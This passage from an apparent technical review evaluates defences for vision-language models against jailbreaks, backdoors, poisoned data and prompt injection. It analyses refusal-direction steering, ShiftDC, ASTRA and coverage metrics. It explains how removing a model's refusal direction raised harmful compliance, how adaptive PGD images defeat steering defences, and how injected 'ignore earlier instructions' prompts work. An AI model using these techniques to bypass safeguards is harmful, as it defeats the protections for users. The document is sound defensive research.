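$$P(d,a) = P(d,R)\,P(D,R)^{-1}\,P(D,a).$$

Real tables will have low rank only approximately. Lipton and colleagues showed that a game close to a low-rank one has an approximate solution with few strategies. If every entry is within $\eta$ of a low-rank table, the worst-case payoff of the mixture optimal for the low-rank table is within $2\eta$ of the best achievable on the real one.

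They also proved a result that doesn't depend on rank. If each player has $n$ strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, there is an approximate equilibrium that uses at most about $12 \ln n/\epsilon^2$ strategies and in which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. They proved this by drawing strategies at random from an exact equilibrium and showing that the sample behaves almost like the original. For $n = 73$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ the bound is about 5,150, so it doesn't help someone with 15 defences. It is useful when the number of strategies is very large.

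Describing attacks by axes doesn't guarantee that the game has low rank. Stein and colleagues proved that a game with continuous payoffs has finite rank exactly when its payoffs are finite sums of products like the one above, but using a deep network doesn't guarantee that the sum is short. Sun and colleagues give each attack an arrow on an axis rather than a number, so the rank has to be determined from measurements. A new attack also raises the rank if its payoff column isn't a linear combination of the existing columns.

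### Projection inside the model

"Projection" has several meanings in this field. For Sun and colleagues, it amounts to replacing an attack's description with its position on the axes. In PGD, it means moving a pixel back within the attacker's budget. In some other defences, it means replacing the whole input image with a similar one from the set of realistic images that a generative network has learned. Lindqvist and Izmailov (2020), in *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, note that attackers had overcome earlier defences of this kind because the projecting network has gradients too. Their own version moves images to a deliberately different set.

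The geometric meaning applies to a model's activations, the vectors of several thousand numbers that each layer computes for each token. The projection of a vector $m$ onto a direction $s$ is the part of $m$ that lies along $s$:

$$\mathrm{proj}_s(m) = \frac{m\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s.$$

If $m = (3,1)$ and $s = (2,0)$, the projection of $m$ onto $s$ is $(3,0)$ and the remainder is $(0,1)$. A defender can use the size of the projection to flag inputs that lie far along a harmful direction. The probe in Anthropic's classifiers is a detector of this general type. The defender can also steer the model by adding or subtracting a vector while the model answers.

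Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction that mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate examples.

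Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Removing it made them more likely to comply with harmful ones. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 7% to 79%. Users of open-weight models can make the same change, so the discovery helped attackers at least as much as defenders.

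Later work found more than one direction involved in refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises studies that found families of directions controlling refusal and a separate direction for harmfulness. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Describing activations can therefore take many dimensions even when one number describes most of the effect on behaviour, which is what mainly matters to a defender choosing between defences.

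### Removing the effect of a picture

A picture can move a model's activations away from refusal. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained simple classifiers to tell safe from unsafe requests using the model's activations. The classifiers were about 90% accurate with text alone, but only about 65% accurate with pictures. When a text-trained classifier was applied to requests with pictures, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. Even a blank image moved activations towards the side classified as safe.

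Their defence, ShiftDC, removes that push. It computes a safety direction $s$ by subtracting the average activation for unsafe text from the average for safe text. For each new request, the model writes a caption of the picture, and ShiftDC compares the activation with the picture, $x_{\text{image}}$, with the activation when the caption replaces it, $x_{\text{caption}}$. It then subtracts the part of the difference that lies along $s$:

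$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \mathrm{proj}_s\big(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}\big).$$

The rest of the difference, which carries the picture's content, stays. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests written inside images fell from 69.3% to 39.7% on the MM-SafetyBench test set and from 62.4% to 8.5% on the FigStep test set. The model's score on a general test of visual ability fell only from 30.5 to 30.4.

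The formula has a weakness that these tests may not reveal. It sets the activation's position along $s$ to that of the caption, whether this moves the activation towards the safe or the unsafe side. If the picture shows something harmful that the caption misses, and this would have pushed the activation towards the unsafe side, ShiftDC removes that warning.

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared several directions on five models, at three layers each. They also subtracted random directions of the same size to test whether any large disturbance would restore refusals. When a picture was added to requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B always refused without one, the model refused only 15.9% of them. Subtracting the average shift caused by harmless pictures at the middle layer raised this to 61.9%,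 while subtracting a random direction there left it at 15.9%. The average shift clearly outperformed the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

The directions do not carry over between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activation vectors with the same number of dimensions, but their directions were nearly perpendicular, and neither direction worked in the other model. No method was best in every case. On Qwen2.5-VL, a written instruction to ignore the image worked better than any subtraction, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

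The measured benefit also depends heavily on how refusals are scored. In these figures, an answer counts as a refusal only if its first words match a list of typical phrases. When Yin and colleagues had another language model judge the answers, the average gain fell from 41 percentage points to 8, mostly because the judge already counted many of the original answers as refusals.

### Testing the conditions on measured results

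Yin and colleagues' results can serve as a real payoff table. Each entry below is the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse, combined over all models and layers, for one of four collections of jailbreaks that use pictures. Yin and colleagues' versions of CMRM and ShiftDC use only a comparable direction, without the rest of each method.

| What the defence subtracts | FigStep | HADES | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench |
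|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 68.7% | 56.0% | 95.4% |
| Random direction | 59.1% | 69.7% | 57.0% | 96.8% |
| Refusal direction from text (CMRM) | 43.9% | 50.5% | 38.2% | 81.5% |
| Average shift from harmless pictures | 34.5% | 48.5% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| Extra shift from jailbreak pictures (ShiftDC) | 27.5% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 71.7% |

If a tester treats the four collections as one class, the condition on $\epsilon$ fails badly. Rates against the average-shift defence range from 30.0% to 78.0%, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.48. But this has little effect on the choice of defence. The minimax choice is the ShiftDC direction, with a worst case of 71.7%, and a tester using only FigStep, HADES or MM-SafetyBench would pick it. A tester using only JailBreakV would pick the average shift, whose worst case is 6.3 points higher.

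This works because the collections rank the defences in nearly the same order, although some collections contain attacks that are much harder to stop. Adding one number for each defence to one number for each collection reproduces every entry to within 7 points. A table of exactly that form has rank at most 2, and any single attack in it is enough to find the best defence. The condition on $\epsilon$ is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Attacks that rank the defences alike are enough for choosing a defence, but measuring how safe it is requires attacks that succeed about equally often. A tester who relied on FigStep would have chosen well but reported 27.5% instead of 71.7%.

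The data make choosing a defence from a few axes look easier than it is. Combining results across models hides the cases where the order changes. For instance, the ShiftDC direction reduced refusals by 9 points at one layer of Pixtral-12B. The attacks were also all static, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the direction could look for an image whose shift has only a small projection onto it.

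### Attacks designed against a direction

ASTRA, the method of Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, is one of the few steering defences whose developers tested it against an adaptive attacker. It computes its direction from attacks on images instead of from text:

1. Use PGD to make 16 adversarial images.
2. Hide random sets of visual tokens in each image, 96 times, and fit a linear model to estimate how much each token contributes to the jailbreak.
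3. Hide the 15 tokens with the largest contributions and record how the model's activation changes. The average change over the images is the steering vector $v$.

While the model writes its answer, ASTRA changes the activation $h$ of each new token to

$$h - \alpha \max\!\left(\frac{(h-h_0)\cdot v}{\|h-h_0\|\,\|v\|}\,\|h\|,\; 0\right)\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $h_0$ is the average activation over many ordinary inputs and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The maximum leaves an activation alone if it does not point towards $v$, which protects harmless requests. Subtracting $h_0$ is necessary because activations cluster far from the origin, so they all make similar angles with $v$. Without this step, the success rate of jailbreaks on Qwen2-VL at a budget of 16 was 50.0%. With it, the rate was 6.1%. The defence added about half a millisecond per token, and scores on ordinary tasks changed little.

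The adaptive attacker knew the model, $v$, $h_0$ and $\alpha$, and ran PGD against the defended model. The table gives jailbreak success rates.

| Model and budget | No defence | ASTRA, static attack | ASTRA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, 16 | 44.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, 64 | 49.1% | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, 16 | 67.3% | 6.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, 64 | 71.8% | 18.2% | 59.1% |

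Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA still gives robust protection in most cases. That is fair for MiniGPT-4, but on Qwen2-VL with a budget of 16, about 85% of the apparent protection disappeared under the adaptive attack. The static and adaptive attacks both use PGD with the same budget, so they have the same position on the noise axis, yet their success rates against the same defence differ by 52 points.

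ASTRA's steering vectors also gave some protection against attacks that were not used to compute them, which supports the idea that different jailbreaks share a direction. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate of a text-only attack fell from 92.7% to 14.6%. However, one direction did not cover every attack. On Qwen2-VL, the success rate of harmful requests written inside images fell only from 38.8% to 33.8%.

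An attack can get around a steering direction without using gradients. *SteerProbe* (2026) tests three steering defences on harmful requests with changed wording, changed images or both. Each defence lost protection on some of the new versions, even when the researchers chose the changes in advance.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces NullSteer, a defence designed to leave harmless requests unaffected. It first finds the directions in which activations for harmless requests have no component. If $N$ is the projection onto these directions, then $Nx = 0$ for every such activation $x$, and a correction computed from $Nx$ leaves it unchanged. Activations for harmful requests usually have some component in these directions, which NullSteer uses to push them towards refusal. But if an attacker can find a harmful request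 whose activation also satisfies $Nx = 0$, NullSteer will not correct it.

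## What the tests of fifteen defences show

Sun and colleagues ran experiments that measured some of the payoffs needed to judge whether three axes are enough to choose a defence. They tested several defences against each kind of attack, but did not test any one defence against all the attacks.

| Attack | Model | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images and captions | CLIP | Flickr30K, a set of 31,783 photographs with five captions each |
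| Jailbreak through a perturbed image | MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 40 harmful instructions |
| Backdoor through a perturbed image | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | AI-generated pictures |
| Harmful question written in an image | MiniGPT-4 (13B), GPT-4o | 50 harmful questions |
| Poisoned training data | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 500 captioned pictures of dogs |
| Prompt injection | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text messages to sort into spam and not spam |

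All of these models are old by now. CLIP dates from 2021, and the newest of them, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024.

### Perturbed images and captions

Without an attack, CLIP found the right caption for 77.9% of the photographs. The text attack changed one token, and the image attack used projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 2. The other two attacks changed both the text and the image, one separately and the other in coordination. The table shows CLIP's accuracy under each attack.

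| Defence | Text attack | Image attack | Separate attack | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 28.8% | 17.0% | 6.6% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 48.9% | 66.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% |
| JPEG compression | 61.5% | 78.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Restoration by a neural network | 59.7% | 75.5% | 54.5% | 45.2% |
| Spelling and grammar correction | 63.5% | 28.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% |
| JPEG compression and text correction | 62.9% | 78.6% | 60.3% | 51.8% |

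Coordination made the attack clearly stronger, and some of the advantage remained against the best defence, where accuracy was 51.8% with coordination and 60.3% without it. Nearly all of that defence's benefit came from JPEG compression. The text correction recovered less than 2 of the 16 points lost to the text attack, presumably because the substituted word was usually spelled correctly.

In the text-attack column, where the images are unaltered, cleaning them with JPEG compression lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but reducing the number of brightness levels lowered it by almost 13.

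### Jailbreaks through perturbed images

For the jailbreaks, Sun and colleagues compared image cleaning with a filter on the model's answers. Attack success rates were as follows.

| Budget | No defence | JPEG compression | Output filter | Filter and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 32 | 80% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 64 | 47.5% | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| 255 (no limit) | 85% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

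The filter did far better than compression at every budget. The differences between the two right-hand columns are too small to interpret, because a single harmful answer out of 40 changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. A defence that lets through 7% of attacks on average would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 40.

The filter uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to check whether an answer contains or implies any of ten kinds of content. These include legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations, so the filter would probably block many useful answers. The results don't include the filter's false positive rate.

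Sun and colleagues report that cleaning plus filtering reduces the success rate to between 0 and 2.5%. To get these rates, the defender must choose the cleaning method after seeing the attack, using neural restoration at a budget of 64 and JPEG compression at the other budgets. A defender who must commit to one combination can only guarantee a rate of at most 5%. The table's max-min value is therefore 2.5%, and its min-max value is 5%.

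The backdoor attacks succeeded 15% of the time when they perturbed the corners of an image, 20% when they perturbed the border and 96% when they perturbed the whole image. JPEG compression and the output filter each reduced all three rates to zero.

### Harmful questions written in images

FigStep, the attack in this test, puts a harmful question into a picture as text. The defence for MiniGPT-4 used character-recognition software to extract the text. For GPT-4o, which can read text in pictures itself, the defence was a system prompt telling the model to check the question for risks.

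| Model and form of question | No defence | Text recognition | Output filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, typed | 40% | not tested | 34% | not tested |
| MiniGPT-4, in image | 64% | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, typed | 40% | 38% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, in image | 32% | 24% | 8% | 14% |

The survey's summary gives an attack success rate of about 8% for text recognition and the filter together, but in the table that figure is for the filter alone on GPT-4o. The table gives rates of 20% and 14% for the combination on questions in images. Adding text recognition to the filter on GPT-4o let through three more harmful answers out of 50, which may be due to chance.

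These results count against the survey's conclusion that output filters keep attack success near zero however strong the perturbation is. When people simply typed the questions, MiniGPT-4 gave 20 harmful answers and the filter stopped three of them.

### Poisoned training data

Three detectors searched the pictures of dogs for examples poisoned by swapped captions, Nightshade or Object-Backdoor. The alignment score, which measures how well a caption matches its image, caught 92.6% of the swapped captions, 89.4% of the Nightshade examples and 77.2% of the Object-Backdoor examples, and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean examples. A detector that compared visual features worked perfectly on Nightshade but poorly on Object-Backdoor, and did worst on swapped captions, catching only 21.6%. A detector that looked for unusual training losses caught at most 18% of the poisoned examples from any attack.

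Sun and colleagues summarise these results with the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. If a detector catches a share $h$ of the poisoned examples and flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, and there are $r$ clean examples for each poisoned one, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1 + h + rf}.$$

The published scores match $r = 1$, meaning equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. For swapped captions, this gives a score of 0.88. If only 1% of the training data were poisoned, $r$ would be 99 and the same detector would score 0.09, because it would discard about 20 clean examples for every poisoned one.

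### Prompt injection

In the prompt-injection test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to recognise spam, and the injected instruction was to detect hate speech instead. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught. The language-model filter uses a model to judge whether the message is safe, and task counting checks whether it contains more than one task.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Language-model filter | Task counting | Known-answer detection | DataSentinel |
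|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 6% | 86% | 71% | 4% | 100% |
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 7% | 89% | 69% | 77% | 100% |
| Fake completed answer | 14% | 100% | 97% | 13% | 100% |
| Special characters | 4% | 83% | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| Combination of these | 59% | 95% | 95% | 63% | 100% |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | | 69% | 33% | 0% | 1% |

DataSentinel, the detector trained with a minimax game, clearly did best in this test, but the test was fairly easy. Four of the five attacks seldom worked even without a defence. The genuine and injected tasks were also of different kinds, and Liu and colleagues had already found that DataSentinel misses most optimised attacks when both tasks are of the same kind.

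Known-answer detection missed between 23% and 96% of attack inputs in these tests. It did much better in Liu and colleagues' tests, where it missed at most 21% of inputs from existing attacks. The two teams probably used different detection models. If so, the result depends heavily on the model as well as the method.

### The Defense Coverage Index

To compare the defences, Sun and colleagues define a Defense Coverage Index, or DCI. Let $A$ be the list of attacks, and let $\mathbf{1}(d,a)$ be 1 if defence $d$ meets a preset standard against attack $a$ and 0 if it does not. Then

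$$\text{DCI}(d,A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}(d,a).$$

The baseline is $1/|A|$, the score of a defence designed for one attack that stops only that attack. A higher score counts as "acceleration", because the defender no longer needs a new defence for every attack. This baseline is easy to beat when few attacks are tested. With four attacks it is 0.25, so a defence that stops two counts as acceleration. The baseline also assumes that a defence made for one attack never stops another, but JPEG compression alone removed all three backdoors.

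Recomputing the index from the published results gives the printed value for most defences, but not for all.

| Defence | Attacks | Standard | Printed DCI | Recomputed DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Image jailbreaks | Success below 5% | 0.50 | 0.50, or 1.00 if 5% passes |
| Filter and neural restoration | Image jailbreaks | Success below 5% | 0.50 | 0.25, or 0.75 if 5% passes |
| Text recognition and filter | Questions in images | Success below 20% | 0.50 | 0.25, or 0.50 if 20% passes |
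| Alignment score | Poisoned data | F1 above 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Task counting | Prompt injection | F1 above 0.85 and fewer successes | 0.40 | 0 with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs |
| Known-answer detection | Prompt injection | F1 above 0.85 and fewer successes | 0.80 | At most 0.20 |

The printed scores are inconsistent for borderline results. The output filter gets 0.50 only if a result of exactly 5% counts as a failure, while text recognition with the filter gets 0.50 only if a result of exactly 20% counts as a pass.

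The mix of clean and attacked inputs doesn't affect the F1 score of known-answer detection, because the detector raised no false alarms. With $f = 0$ the score is $2h/(1+h)$, which exceeds 0.85 only if $h$ is above 0.74, as it was for one of the five attacks. The printed score of 0.80 matches the share of attacks that succeeded less often than before, which was four of the five. By that rule the language-model filter would score 1.00, but its printed score is 0.

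Even when calculated correctly, the index depends heavily on the standard. In the caption test, JPEG compression alone scores 0.50 and JPEG with text correction scores 1.00, although their accuracies never differ by more than 2 points. JPEG alone missed the standard by 0.3 points against the text attack. Against the coordinated attack, its accuracy was exactly 50%, and the standard required more than 50%. Reducing brightness levels scores 0 against the backdoors, where attack success had to stay below 5%, but it would score 1.00 with the 20% limit from the FigStep test.

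The index also leaves out how long each defence takes to run. According to Sun and colleagues, JPEG compression takes less than a hundredth of a second per image, while a filter based on a language model adds one to three seconds per query.

### Coverage and the worst case

The DCI is the chance that a defence meets the standard against an attack drawn at random from the list, so a defence that stops 19 of 20 attacks has a DCI of 0.95. A minimax attacker uses the most effective attack they can find. If the twentieth attack always works, the defence fails every time in the worst case, despite its high DCI.

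Which attacks are on the list matters for the same reason. Adding ten variants of an attack that a defence already stops would raise that defence's DCI from 0.95 to 29/30, or about 0.97, without making it any safer or changing its worst case. In the tests above, one jailbreak method at four budgets counts as four attacks.

The two criteria disagree on data from *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which tested four static jailbreaks against GPT-4o with 13 input or output defences. The table shows six of the defences, with coverage calculated for a standard of less than 5% attack success. Among the jailbreaks, CS-DJ distracts the model with extra images, MML disguises the request, and HIMRD splits it between image and text.

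| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD | Coverage | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% | 0 | 56.6% |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0.75 | 14.9% |
| QGuard | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.75 | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18.4% | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 0 | 19.9% |
| AdaShield-S | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 0.50 | 37.9% |
| UniGuard | 3.5% | 6.3% | 49.5% | 3.9% | 0.50 | 49.5% |
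| JailGuard | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% | 0.25 | 56.1% |

Llama Guard 3 covers none of the attacks at the 5% standard, though it would cover all of them at 20%, and it has the third-best worst case of all 13 defences. AdaShield-S covers half the attacks at 5%, but an attacker who uses MML succeeds against it almost twice as often as against Llama Guard 3. The two criteria therefore rank the defences differently, but MLLM-Protector is best under both, since it is the minimax choice and ties for the highest coverage at 5%.

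### Choosing several defences

A defender who can run only $k$ defences might want the set that covers the most attacks. Finding that set is the maximum coverage problem. Checking every set quickly becomes impractical, since there are more than 2 million ways to choose 5 defences out of 50. The greedy method picks the defence that covers the most attacks, then the one that covers the most of the remaining attacks, and repeats this until it has $k$.

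The greedy method can miss the best set of defences. Suppose defence A stops attacks 1 to 3, B stops 4 to 6, and C stops 2 to 5. The best pair is A and B, which stops all six. The greedy method picks C first because it stops the most attacks, and adding either A or B then stops only one more, for a total of five.

The shortfall has a limit, however. Let $M$ be the number of attacks that the best $k$ defences cover together, and $c_i$ the number covered after $i$ greedy picks. At least $M - c_i$ of the attacks in the best set's total are still uncovered. The best set has only $k$ members, so one of them must cover at least $(M-c_i)/k$ of these. The next greedy pick does at least as well, which gives

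$$M - c_{i+1} \le \Big(1-\frac1k\Big)(M-c_i), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad c_k \ge \Big[1-\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k\Big]M.$$

Two greedy picks therefore cover at least 75% of what the best pair covers, and three cover at least 70% of what the best three cover. The guarantee never falls below $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, however many picks are made.

A minimax defender wants to cover every attack, because the attacker can use any that is left uncovered. If some set of $k$ defences covers all $n$ attacks, the same inequality shows that about $k\ln n$ greedy picks are enough to cover them. With 73 attacks and $k = 5$, that is 22 picks, many more than five.

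The greedy method works well on Jia and colleagues' data. It starts with QGuard, which covers three attacks, and can then add JailGuard, which covers the fourth. If the system blocks whatever either detector flags, each attack succeeds no more often against the pair than against whichever detector stops it more often, so the highest success rate among the four attacks is at most 3.1%. This guarantee covers only these four static attacks. The results don't include refusal rates for harmless requests, and each added detector adds its own false alarms.

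The calculation assumes that a combination stops every attack that any of its members stops. This is true of detectors that run side by side on the same input, but not of all defences. In the caption test, text correction met the standard against the text attack, but the combination failed when neural restoration was added, because the restoration slightly damaged unaltered images. JPEG compression and text correction together met the standard against the coordinated attack, though neither did alone.

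### Static tests overestimate robustness

Apart from sampling error, the tests give an upper bound on how well a given defence performs, because they cover only some of the available attacks and the best attack may succeed more often than those tested. Sun and colleagues describe their approach as giving a lower bound instead. Their formula for the game includes adaptive attackers, but the experiments ran existing attacks.

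The jailbreak results show that the search for the worst attack was incomplete. A budget of 64 allows every perturbation that a budget of 32 does, so the best attack at 64 must be at least as strong. But the measured success rate fell from 80% at 32 to 47.5% at 64. The attack at 64 was evidently more than 30 points short of the best one available, even without a defence. Jia and colleagues ran the same jailbreak method on the same model, using a stricter definition of success, and measured 47.9%. A newer method, JPS, reached 62.9%.

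Some of the defences that rank best here, including DataSentinel, later failed adaptive tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* and *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026).

Static tests are more reliable when a defence fails than when it succeeds, because an adaptive attacker can always reuse the static attack. The experiments therefore rule out several options for these models and tasks. Text correction doesn't protect CLIP against perturbed images, unusual training losses don't reveal poisoned captions, and a filter that flags 69% of harmless messages is useless for sorting text messages. The comparison also shows that an output filter can stop image jailbreaks that survive compression, and that coordinated perturbations are harder to undo than separate ones.

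### Newer comparisons

More recent tests only partly overlap with this comparison. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) retested eight defences against prompt injection, including DataSentinel, on tasks ranging from answering questions to summarising long reports. Jinyuan Jia worked on both *PIArena* and DataSentinel. The injected instructions had realistic aims, such as inserting phishing links or advertisements. The team also built an attacker that rewrites its text based on how the defence reacts, without access to the model's internals. None of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed had used adaptive attacks.

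Defences that worked on some tasks failed on others, and the adaptive attacker got past many of them. Geng and colleagues also found that attacks often succeeded against GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to older models like GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the injected task matched the genuine one, the attack amounted to planting false information, and many defences had no effect.

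*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 detectors for agents that browse the web, using 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, and 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. Some detectors recognised explicit instructions and visible changes to images with moderate to high accuracy. They mostly failed when an attack contained no explicit instruction or altered the pixels imperceptibly. Combining detectors caught more attacks but slightly increased false alarms, and some attacks still escaped both the text and the image detectors.

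Newer models can be more vulnerable than older ones to some attacks. In Jia and colleagues' tests, MML succeeded 15.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 0.7% against LLaVA-1.5. FigStep showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 4.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 15.5% against LLaVA-1.5. MML requires the model to work out a disguised request, which LLaVA-1.5 probably can't do. Tests on old models may therefore miss attacks that depend on a model's abilities.

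*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some newer support to the preference for output filters. Its black-box attackers tried to extract confidential information, adapting over as many as 500 rounds. Output filtering let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model itself eventually failed. The strongest of these lasted 247 to 277 rounds, so they would have passed a shorter test. But a filter can recognise a secret that the defender already knows much more easily than it can judge whether an arbitrary answer is harmful, as the filter in Sun and colleagues' tests had to do.
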